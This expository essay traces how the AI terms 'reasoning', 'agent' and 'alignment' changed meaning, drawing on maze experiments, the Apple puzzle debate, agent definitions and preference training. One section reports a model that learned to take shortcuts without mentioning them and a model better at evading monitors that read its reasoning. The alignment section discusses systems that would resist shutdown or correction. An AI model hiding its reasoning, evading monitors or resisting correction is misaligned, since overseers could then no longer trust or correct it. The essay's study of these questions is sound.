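Intermediate steps helped a great deal, even when they were the wrong steps for the maze. The models trained on swapped records never produced a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they usually did better than the models trained on correct records. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that it matters more for the steps to be consistent than to be meaningful.

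One model had first learned from mazes with scattered walls and correct working. Further training on checked answers raised its accuracy on mazes of the same kind from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of its correct answers that had valid working from 81.1% to 43.4%. The equivalent model for loop-free mazes also improved, but its working stayed about as valid as before.

The swapped models are the important result. A model that writes out a search of the wrong maze and then gives the right path can't have found the path by the search it wrote. This proves that text can improve answers without describing how the model reaches them. It doesn't prove that large commercial models work this way, since these models had about 380 million parameters and knew nothing but mazes. (The researchers did get broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a general language model with 8 billion parameters.)

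The models trained on correct working are weaker evidence. On familiar loop-free mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths came with entirely valid working. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the figure should be 100% if the working produced the answer, but their check rejects a record of thousands of tokens for a single illegal step. Their better evidence comes from mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, where the model found a path only 16.2% of the time and barely half of those paths came with valid working.

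### The argument over "thinking"

In a position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues from the same Arizona State University group conclude that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking traces. They argue that the name is wishful and poorly supported, gives users false confidence and leads to fruitless research. They make fun of the "aha" moment that DeepSeek reported, in which R1 wrote "aha" as if it had suddenly realised something. A person who says "aha" has usually just had a change of mind, whereas the only thing that has changed when the model computes its next token is that its input now contains the word "aha".

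Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than their title suggests. They accept that the tokens improve answers. They also accept that the text may sometimes make sense as reasoning, but they think this could be a coincidence, since the models learned from human writing that contains such reasoning. They exclude from their argument the commands that a model sends to other software, which that software must be able to interpret. They advise users to check the answer and ignore how convincing the text sounds.

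Their evidence on false confidence comes from an experiment in which people couldn't check the answers. Participants who saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, trusted the model more whether it was right or wrong. That is a good reason to be careful about displaying the text. It is less clear that renaming it would help, because the experiment tested the effect of showing the text, not of calling it "thinking".

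Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that the text is not a faithful explanation but think critics should also say what the tokens do. A language model keeps nothing in memory between one token and the next except the text itself. If *S*ₖ is the text so far and *M* is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. They compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose your memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever you needed for the next round. You might leave out most of your calculations, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

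Their mathematical example is a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It writes down each number and uses all the earlier ones to find the next. The program needs the written numbers to get 42, but they don't explain how it got there. It could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The program would work equally well, but anyone who read the written numbers literally would be wrong about every one.

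This seems a better account than Kambhampati's description of the tokens as "mumblings", because it explains why they help. It also suggests that the text of a long solution is probably relevant, since any result the model needs later has to be there in some form. But Levy and colleagues show only that a model *could* use a private code. A model that has learned from human writing may not need one, because it can easily record that x = 7 by writing "x = 7". Experiments are needed to determine how often models depart from the ordinary meaning of what they write.

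Experiments so far suggest that only some of the thinking text affects a model's answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a hint into the thinking text of three open models and compared the answers with those the models gave otherwise, over 45,000 samples in all. The thinking text influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

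Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical view, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind one of its recent proofs. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. A rewritten summary can help mathematicians understand a proof, but it's poor evidence of how the model found it.

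### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Other critics questioned whether the models could solve the problems at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

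Ordinary models matched or outperformed reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on hard ones. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for such tasks.

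Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Lawsen also objected to grading the Tower of Hanoi on a complete list of moves. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability

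P = pᵀ.

At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in only about 8% of attempts, even if it knew the method perfectly. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen says the sample was small.

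Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Lawsen first argued that the models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they reached their output limit, but had to correct the calculation. The limit was enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen now says that the models cut long answers short. The program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and a model could have memorised the solution. Apple's inclusion of impossible river-crossing puzzles doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

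Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. It did much better at River Crossing once they removed the impossible cases. It could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer solutions exist.

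Apple found a real weakness in the models of 2025, but its broader conclusion doesn't follow. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 handwritten moves, and nobody would say that they couldn't reason. It is more accurate to say that the models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures. The New York University researcher Tal Linzen told Quanta Magazine that this matters whatever one calls it. Bubeck says the Apple results came from a quirk of training that is absent from OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

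### What the proofs of 2026 settle

Mathematical results from 2026 have since made the argument about whether these systems can solve hard problems outdated. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Kambhampati responded, "We are in wondrous times".

In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October OpenAI proved the Unique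 Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

These systems meet a demanding standard for reasoning in the problem-solving sense. Their proofs must also be valid, a requirement researchers had dropped in 2022, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. The label "reasoning" was inflated in 2022 because a model could qualify for it by writing out steps and doing better on school arithmetic. The stronger meaning now fits in mathematics, but it is harder to say how far it applies in law or medicine, where no program can check every step of an argument.

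The proofs also cast doubt on Kambhampati's explanation of how the models work. Kambhampati suspects that they perform "approximate retrieval", using the intermediate tokens to retrieve and combine pieces of their training data. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof contains a completely new construction. Even if the model assembled that construction from familiar pieces, most human mathematics is made the same way, so calling the process retrieval would not distinguish it from reasoning.

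### What the proofs leave open

A proof checker checks only the finished proof, not the text the model wrote before it. Lean would accept the proof even if that text were full of errors or, as in the maze experiment, about something else. The results of 2026 therefore show very little about reasoning in the process sense.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, partly because the model took shortcuts without mentioning them. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

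The starting figure implies that before the penalty the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of the shortcuts it took, which is hard to explain if the text is meaningless. But the later figure makes it just as hard to treat the text as a transcript of thought. OpenAI's tests point to the same weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

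Faithfulness therefore seems to be a matter of degree and to depend on how a company trains its model. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy removes one incentive to hide things, but a reward based only on the answer still gives the model no particular reason to explain itself accurately.

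## How the meaning of "agent" has changed

"Agent" never had a strict technical meaning like the one "reasoning" had in the days of theorem provers. In everyday English, an agent is usually someone who acts for someone else, such as a travel agent. Philosophers use the word for a being that acts on its own intentions and is often responsible for the results. Computer scientists have drawn on both senses since the 1970s, and they started with a very loose definition.

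Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in AI to *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973), which proposed building AI programs from a single kind of object, the actor. In *Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation*, Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues called an actor an "active agent" that performs its part whenever a script calls for it. Their examples of actors included numbers, data structures and logical formulae, so even the number 7 could be an agent by this definition. The word was used only to explain a style of programming, not to market products.

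"Agent" had a more ambitious sense by 1984. In an interview that year, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Steve Jobs said he thought computers would stop being tools and become "agents", as if a little person inside the box had started to anticipate what you want. He expected this to mature by the early 1990s.

### The software agents of the 1990s

By the early 1990s the word "agent" was fashionable, and the consultancy Ovum predicted that agent technology would be a $3.5 billion industry by 2000. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveyed the research and found no definition that everyone accepted. Researchers used the word for anything from a program as simple as a subroutine to a system with beliefs or even emotions. Carl Hewitt, who co-wrote the 1973 paper, had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for agent researchers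 as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI.

Wooldridge and Jennings didn't think disagreement was necessarily a problem, since people can build useful things without agreeing on terminology. But they warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They therefore described a weak notion of agency that most researchers could accept. It has four parts:

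- Autonomy: the system works without people intervening directly, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as responding to events.

"Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" (1995) also defines a "stronger notion" of an agent, which adds concepts normally reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. A system can meet this definition because researchers describe or design it using those concepts, even if it is no better at its job.

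This notion is too broad, because one can describe almost anything in such terms. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, because we already have a simpler explanation of how a switch works. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs words like "believes" and "wants". This definition rules out the light switch but makes agency depend partly on how well the observer understands the machine.

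Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) proposed a formal definition to separate agents from ordinary software. An autonomous agent had to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affected what it would sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, but a thermostat does, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it will measure next.

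### Why textbooks count the thermostat

Andrew's *What is an agent?* quotes Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which applies the word to anything we can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, including a thermostat. Andrew points out that the breadth was deliberate, because Russell and Norvig were defining AI as a whole, which they saw as the study of agents. They needed a word that covered every system the field might study, good or bad.

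In a 1999 textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge accepted that any control system can be viewed as an agent, including a program that changes an icon when email arrives. He reserved the more demanding criteria for an *intelligent* agent, which must be reactive, pro-active and sociable. A procedure that pursues a goal is easy to write, and so is one that responds to events. Wooldridge thought the hard part was balancing the two, so that a system neither carries on with a hopeless plan nor drops its goal whenever something happens, and this problem was still essentially unsolved in 1999.

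Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, use the word for whatever chooses the actions. At each step *t* the agent observes a state *s*ₜ and chooses an action

aₜ = π(sₜ),

where π, the policy, is its rule for choosing. A thermostat has a policy with two entries: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; otherwise turn it off. But that policy never changes, and according to Bent, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook says that an agent should also learn from its own experience.

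All these meanings were public, and specialists knew that calling a program an "agent" implied little about its abilities. Most of the prestige came from the adjective "intelligent", which companies usually left out when they adopted the word "agent" in the 2020s.

### A language model that calls tools

In the newest sense, an agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The user sets a goal. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. If *h*ₜ is the text so far, *M* the model and *o*ₜ the result of its request, then

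aₜ = M(hₜ) and hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ,

where ⊕ again means adding to the end. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit that the developer has set. The writer Chip Huyen, whose guide Willison (2025), in *Agents*, recommends, connects this to the older textbooks by treating tools that only read information as sensors and tools that change something as actuators.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the process itself, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so in its terminology a workflow is agentic but is not an agent.

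LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, used a looser definition. In *What is an agent?* (2024), its chief executive, Harrison Chase, defined an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which step the program runs next. Chase admitted that this includes a model choosing between two paths, which most people would not call an agent. He preferred to follow the AI researcher Andrew Ng and describe systems as agentic to different degrees. This is sensible engineering advice, but it also suited LangChain, which argued that more agentic systems had more need of its tools.

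Google's definition starts out much more demanding. Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?*, updated in April 2026, says that agents pursue goals for users and show "reasoning, planning, and memory", with some autonomy to decide, learn and adapt. But the same page later classes AI assistants as agents even though the user makes the decisions, and it includes agents for question answering and chit-chat. It also lists "workflow agents", although a Google white paper, *Introduction to Agents and Agent architectures* (2025), had ruled out an AI model "in a static workflow" as an agent five months earlier.

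Anthropic and LangChain define an agent by how it works, which an engineer can check by reading the code, while Google defines it by what it can do, which requires testing. A program that runs tools in a loop and fails every task is still an agent by Anthropic's definition, but probably not by Google's.

### Has usage converged?

Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter, which Google's Gemini sorted into 13 groups. But in September 2025 Willison argued in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that people who build software with language models had settled on one definition, a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Hannah Moran of Anthropic had given almost the same definition at a developer conference that May. Willison (2025) complained that speakers there had used the word dozens of times without explaining it.

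Willison limited the claim to engineers, and it's probably right about them. Willison found that business people often meant a replacement for a member of staff. OpenAI used the word inconsistently, both for a feature that operated a web browser and in the name of a programming library, where the meaning was close to the engineers'. Willison (2025) also quotes OpenAI's press pack for an event that October, which defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", a definition that sounds more like Jobs's little person than a loop.

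Anthropic has not kept to its own distinction either. Its e-book for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, invites readers to think of an agent as a "smart digital assistant". Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* places agents at every stage of a workflow that runs in a predetermined order. The two uses are compatible if each stage contains its own loop, but a customer could easily conclude that any step with a model in it is an agent.

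"Agentic" is used even less consistently than "agent". Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, reserve "agentic AI" for teams of specialised agents and use "AI agent" for a single system with tools. Their definition excludes a very capable agent working alone, while Anthropic's includes a fixed sequence of prompts. Researchers nevertheless increasingly use "agentic AI". Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, counted about 273 uses per 100,000 computer science publications in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026.

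LangChain still used the same definition in July 2026, when Ou (2026) wrote in *What is an AI agent?*, a post on its blog, that the meaning of the word "depends on who you ask". Ou proposed six levels of autonomy, similar to those for self-driving cars, but acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on such a scale. Engineers have therefore come to define agents by the same mechanism, but vendors and their customers share no definition, which makes agent washing hard to prove.

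### Bent's three requirements and five dimensions

Bent, a researcher at Duke University, thinks the field should redefine "agent" instead of waiting for agreement. As one example, Bent cites two papers about "agents" from the same leading AI conference. One describes language models that work together on medical decisions, and the other programs that learn to play hide-and-seek. We may learn nothing about one kind of agent from a test designed for the other.

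Bent proposes that a system must meet three requirements to be called an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an up-to-date record of the state of its environment and use it in later decisions. Simple chatbots and programs that only sort inputs into categories do not qualify.

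Systems that pass then get a grade on each of five dimensions. Bent calls the overall result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency". The table gives an example of each grade.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the environment | Factory arm that picks up known parts | Delivery robot that avoids obstacles | Household robot that cooks and cleans |
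| Complexity of goals | Stock system that adjusts to urgent orders | Project assistant that trades deadlines against workload | Tutor that sets new objectives for each student |
| Temporal coherence (continuity over time) | Smart home that remembers recent settings | Assistant that remembers a user across conversations | Research system that draws on experiments from months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | Document sorter that engineers retrain in batches | Inspection system that adjusts to new products | Traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another |
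| Autonomy | Trading program with preset fallbacks | Drone that works around a broken sensor | Factory controller that devises responses to new breakdowns |

Bent uses "autonomy" to mean handling a current problem without help and "learning" to mean doing better next time, two abilities that are easy to confuse. An assistant that remembers its user, manages a calendar, plans travel and makes calls gets an intermediate grade on everything except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. A robot vacuum gets intermediate grades for continuity and autonomy but cannot improve with experience.

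Some researchers would prefer to keep the word broad to avoid excluding promising work. Bent replies that the grades preserve flexibility. Others think that nobody can impose new terminology on a whole field. Bent answers that researchers can adopt the scheme voluntarily by stating which dimensions their system or benchmark covers.

The scheme would be an improvement even if people used it only to describe their systems, but its boundary is less clear than it looks. Bent excludes old expert systems, which apply a fixed set of rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. Bent also allows abstract environments, such as a space of mathematical theorems. If adding a theorem changes an environment, it is hard to see why adding a sentence to a conversation doesn't. The grades have no numerical scale yet, as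 Bent acknowledges, so two honest people could grade the same product differently.

### Four definitions applied to four systems

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to specific systems. Four examples are a mechanical thermostat; a chatbot that answers one prompt and remembers nothing; a fixed pipeline that summarises each incoming email, translates the summary and forwards it; and a 2026 personal agent that can browse the web, send email and buy things. If asked to arrange a trip within a budget, the personal agent might compare flights, find that the first hotel is full, email another and pay for the room.

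Russell and Norvig's broad definition includes all four systems, if a prompt counts as something the chatbot senses and its reply as an action. The weak notion of 1995 excludes the thermostat, which reacts but takes no initiative and does not communicate with other agents. It also excludes the chatbot and the pipeline because they take no initiative, although the pipeline may run all night without supervision. The personal agent has all four properties the weak notion requires, if English counts as a language for communicating with other agents.

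Anthropic would exclude the thermostat because it contains no language model, the chatbot because it uses no tools, and the pipeline because a programmer chose its steps. The thermostat and the pipeline also fall short of Bent's requirements because neither plans, though the thermostat does change its environment. The chatbot fails all three requirements.

| System | Textbook (1995) | Weak notion (1995) | Model directs its own tools (2024) | Three requirements (2025) |
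|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single-prompt chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed pipeline | Yes | No | No | No |
| Personal agent of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three stricter definitions classify every system the same way, though often for different reasons and though they are up to thirty years apart. Small changes to the systems would make them disagree. If the chatbot can search the web until it finds a good restaurant, it runs tools in a loop, as a reader of Willison's simonw newsletter objected. Most engineers would then call it an agent, but Bent would not, since searching changes nothing. If the model in the pipeline chooses whether to translate a summary, the pipeline becomes an agent under LangChain's definition, but probably under no other. The hide-and-seek programs learn and pursue goals, and researchers have called such programs agents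 for decades. The 2024 definitions exclude them because they contain no language model.

### Old loops or new abilities

LaCroix and colleagues think the main novelty of "agentic AI" is the label. An agentic system generates text, calls a tool, stores the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Engineers have built planning loops and controllers of this kind for decades, and LaCroix and colleagues argue that companies have put a language model inside them and now describe the result as if it had initiative. They accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history but object to glosslighting, which in this case leads to headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?"

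Researchers who study systems of many interacting agents have a related complaint. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) call "agentic" a buzzword for their long-established field and say newcomers often neglect its earlier work. They checked agents based on language models for the four properties of the weak notion. The agents could react to new information, and their plans suggested some pro-activeness. But Bădică and colleagues doubted that a system so dependent on prompts was really autonomous, and cited other researchers who argue that developers train these models to answer a user, not to deal with other agents.

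The other reading is that AI systems can now do what the word "agent" implies. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with an imaginary assistant that notices an email accepting its user's conference paper and, without prompting, looks up the cheapest ways to travel there. They said they were not claiming that anything so sophisticated was imminent. This is now an ordinary task for a personal agent, and models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have developed protocols for agents that make payments, according to Petrova and colleagues. The protocols suggest that large companies expect agents to spend real money, though they don't prove that agents shop well.

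The age of the loop is a weak argument against this reading. In 1999 Wooldridge wrote that the programmer of an ordinary computer had to anticipate everything it did. The old controllers mostly had that limitation, but a language model in the same loop can often deal with a fully booked hotel or an error message that no programmer planned for. LaCroix and colleagues are right that connecting a model to a loop takes little engineering, but they leave out the engineering that went into the model. The weak notion also doesn't specify how a system works inside, so a system that behaves as the notion requires can qualify even if its design is old.

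Comparing old and new criteria shows that both readings are right, but about different products. The weak notion is a suitable old criterion because researchers held it long before language models could use tools. A chatbot that picks between two scripts meets LangChain's criterion but fails the old one, so a vendor who sells it as an agent has inflated the term. The personal agent that books the trip meets both. Its autonomy is the most disputable property, because people still set its task and often approve its purchases, but the 1995 definition requires only that the system work without *direct* intervention.

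The everyday sense of "agent" includes accountability, which software can't gain by performing better. A human travel agent who books the wrong week can apologise, refund the money or lose the job. Willison argues that software can't be accountable in this way, and that putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan would make no sense. Somebody who hires an "agent" may assume that responsibility comes with the service, but in practice it stays with the user or the company that supplied the software.

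## How the meaning of "alignment" has changed

Most changes in the meaning of "alignment" in AI have been changes in which two things should match. Researchers who worried about AI far more capable than people popularised the word around 2014, and by 2022 companies were applying it to chatbots whose answers people rated highly. (It also has unrelated technical uses, such as matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation.) At least four senses are still in use.

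| Sense | What should match | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment (2014) | A machine's objective and human values | The objective leaves out something people care about |
| Aligned superintelligence (2014) | The goals of a smarter-than-human system and human interests | The system pursues harmful goals, or pursues good ones unreliably |
| Intent alignment (2018) | What a system is trying to do and what its operator wants | The system is trying to do something else |
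| Preference training (2022) | A model's answers and the choices of human raters | Raters prefer other answers |

### From human values to an operator's wishes

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that counts thermostats as agents, wrote in 2014 that the field should stop aiming for pure intelligence and aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He argued that when a machine optimises an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so may improve the result slightly and the objective doesn't penalise it. A self-driving taxi told only to minimise journey time could make its passenger sick without malfunctioning, because its objective leaves out the passenger's comfort.

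In 2016 Russell and others at Berkeley gave the problem a formal version. They described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward,

R(s, a, b; θ),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the person's action, *b* is the robot's action and θ stands for what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ, so the robot has to work it out by watching. The robot fails if it acts on the wrong θ, however efficiently it does so.

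The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, used the word for a harder case, systems smarter than humans. In a 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called such a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Reliability matters because people may not get a second chance. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, so the agenda included the problem of building one that accepts correction. By this standard, a system is not aligned if it behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

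In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a deliberately narrower definition, now usually called intent alignment. By this definition, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned. The definition does not require the operator's wishes to be good for anyone else, so an assistant that tries to do what a burglar wants is aligned with the burglar.

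This was ordinary specialisation, because Christiano said what the definition left out. The distinction is also useful, because a more capable assistant will probably find out about the oranges, whereas more capability makes an assistant with the wrong aim more dangerous. The definition's weak point is the word "trying", which Christiano admitted was imprecise, and there is no agreed way to observe what a neural network is trying to do.

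### Turning preferences into a reward

The sense that reached the public came from a training method. In 2022 OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and presented it as a way to align language models with what users intend. Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. The researchers then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is roughly

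P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, then in the ideal case the trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

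p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Under this formula, a model can learn to give an answer almost every time when only a modest majority of raters prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to some question and 40% a tactful one, and the original model gave each answer half the time. The reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model will be blunt 60% of the time, matching the split among raters. If β is 0.1, it will be blunt about 98% of the time, and users can't tell from its answers that 40% of raters preferred a tactful answer.

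The raters' reasons are lost too. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that when researchers only ask which answer is better, they don't learn why people preferred it, and they may encourage raters to take shortcuts such as judging by length. A rater who can't check a fact can only reward an answer for looking right. For the older senses of "alignment", the most serious loss is that the score depends only on the answer, so an answer the model wrote to help gets the same score as an identical one it wrote to please.

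Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. LaCroix and colleagues argue that the word "alignment" nevertheless suggests moral harmony between AI and society. Developers can therefore hint at an ethical assurance while committing only to narrow proxies such as reward models.

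### The empty signifier argument

Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that unites people because it has no fixed content, as "change" might in an election campaign. Each group reads its own meaning into the word, and Laclau thought this was how dominant groups keep their position. Hardly anybody objects to AI that follows "some shared human values", a phrase the paper quotes. But Kirk and colleagues also found researchers who wanted AI to match people's standards, motives, goals, expectations or norms of communication. Others wanted it to match people's preferences, which could mean what people choose, what they say they want, or what they would want under ideal conditions.

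Researchers have to resolve this vagueness when they collect data, because somebody has to write the question and hire the people who answer it. Deciding which values to use then means deciding whose values to use. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state two choices in advance. The first is whether the data cover something broad, such as which answer is better, or specific qualities, such as honesty. The second is whether researchers define those qualities for the raters ("prescriptive") or let raters interpret them ("descriptive").

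Google's work on its LaMDA chatbot was specific, in that it named qualities such as safety and informativeness, and prescriptive, in that it derived the definition of safety from Google's own AI principles. In a prescriptive project, disagreement between raters counts as error. Anthropic's early work also named its qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, but let the raters decide what the words meant, which makes their disagreement potentially interesting. Researchers don't always know which of these approaches they are taking. Kirk and colleagues found one early paper that described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and, on the same page, treated disagreement as noise that might be averaged away.

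Stating these choices would make papers easier to compare with little effort, and it is an example of what Olteanu and colleagues call conceptual rigour, or saying clearly what one is studying. But it only addresses problems with datasets. A developer can document both choices perfectly and still not know whether the trained model's goal is to help or to score well. Documentation also doesn't change who decides. Google, for example, stated its definition of safety explicitly but still chose that definition itself.

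Strategic polysemy, unlike an empty signifier, needs reasonably definite senses, so the two call for different responses. If "aligned with human values" is empty, no evidence could show that it is false until someone gives it content. If a company calls its model aligned and then explains, when challenged, that raters preferred its answers, the claim is true in one sense and unsupported in another, and one should ask which sense the company means. Each description seems right for some uses. The phrase is nearly empty in mission statements, but the four senses in the table are definite enough for claims that use them to be false.

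### The complaint about dilution

Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophe think that others have diluted the term "alignment". In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Christiano, who had helped develop preference training, published a post called *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. Christiano worried that companies were using the method to make chatbots inoffensive, and that people who disliked the result would turn against all alignment research, but did not object to the method itself. People disagree about how a chatbot should behave, Christiano pointed out, but nobody wants AI to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, began calling the original problem "notkilleveryoneism", an ugly name that companies are unlikely to use in marketing.

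LaCroix and colleagues object from the other direction. They argue that developers used to call a program's unintended behavior a bug but now call it misalignment, which makes a defect sound like a philosophical disagreement between people and machines. The objection has some merit, but programmers could usually trace a bug to the faulty lines of code and rewrite them. A trained network has no such lines, so a different word for the problem seems reasonable.

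Calling chatbots "aligned" in 2022 was inflation, or very close to it. MIRI's criterion had been that a smarter-than-human system reliably pursues beneficial goals, but chatbots were now called aligned if raters liked their answers. A chatbot could pass that test without anyone having evidence about MIRI's criterion, yet the word still suggested that the system was safe. Nobody had shown that these chatbots failed MIRI's criterion, though, because nobody could apply it to systems so much less capable than their overseers.

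The best argument for the narrow sense of "alignment" is that researchers can test it. Ouyang and colleagues defended their work by arguing that improving present systems quickly shows what works and what doesn't. They conceded that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In 2014 researchers could argue that optimisers exploit gaps in their objectives, but they had no general-purpose chatbots to check. Now they can measure how often raters agree, or whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

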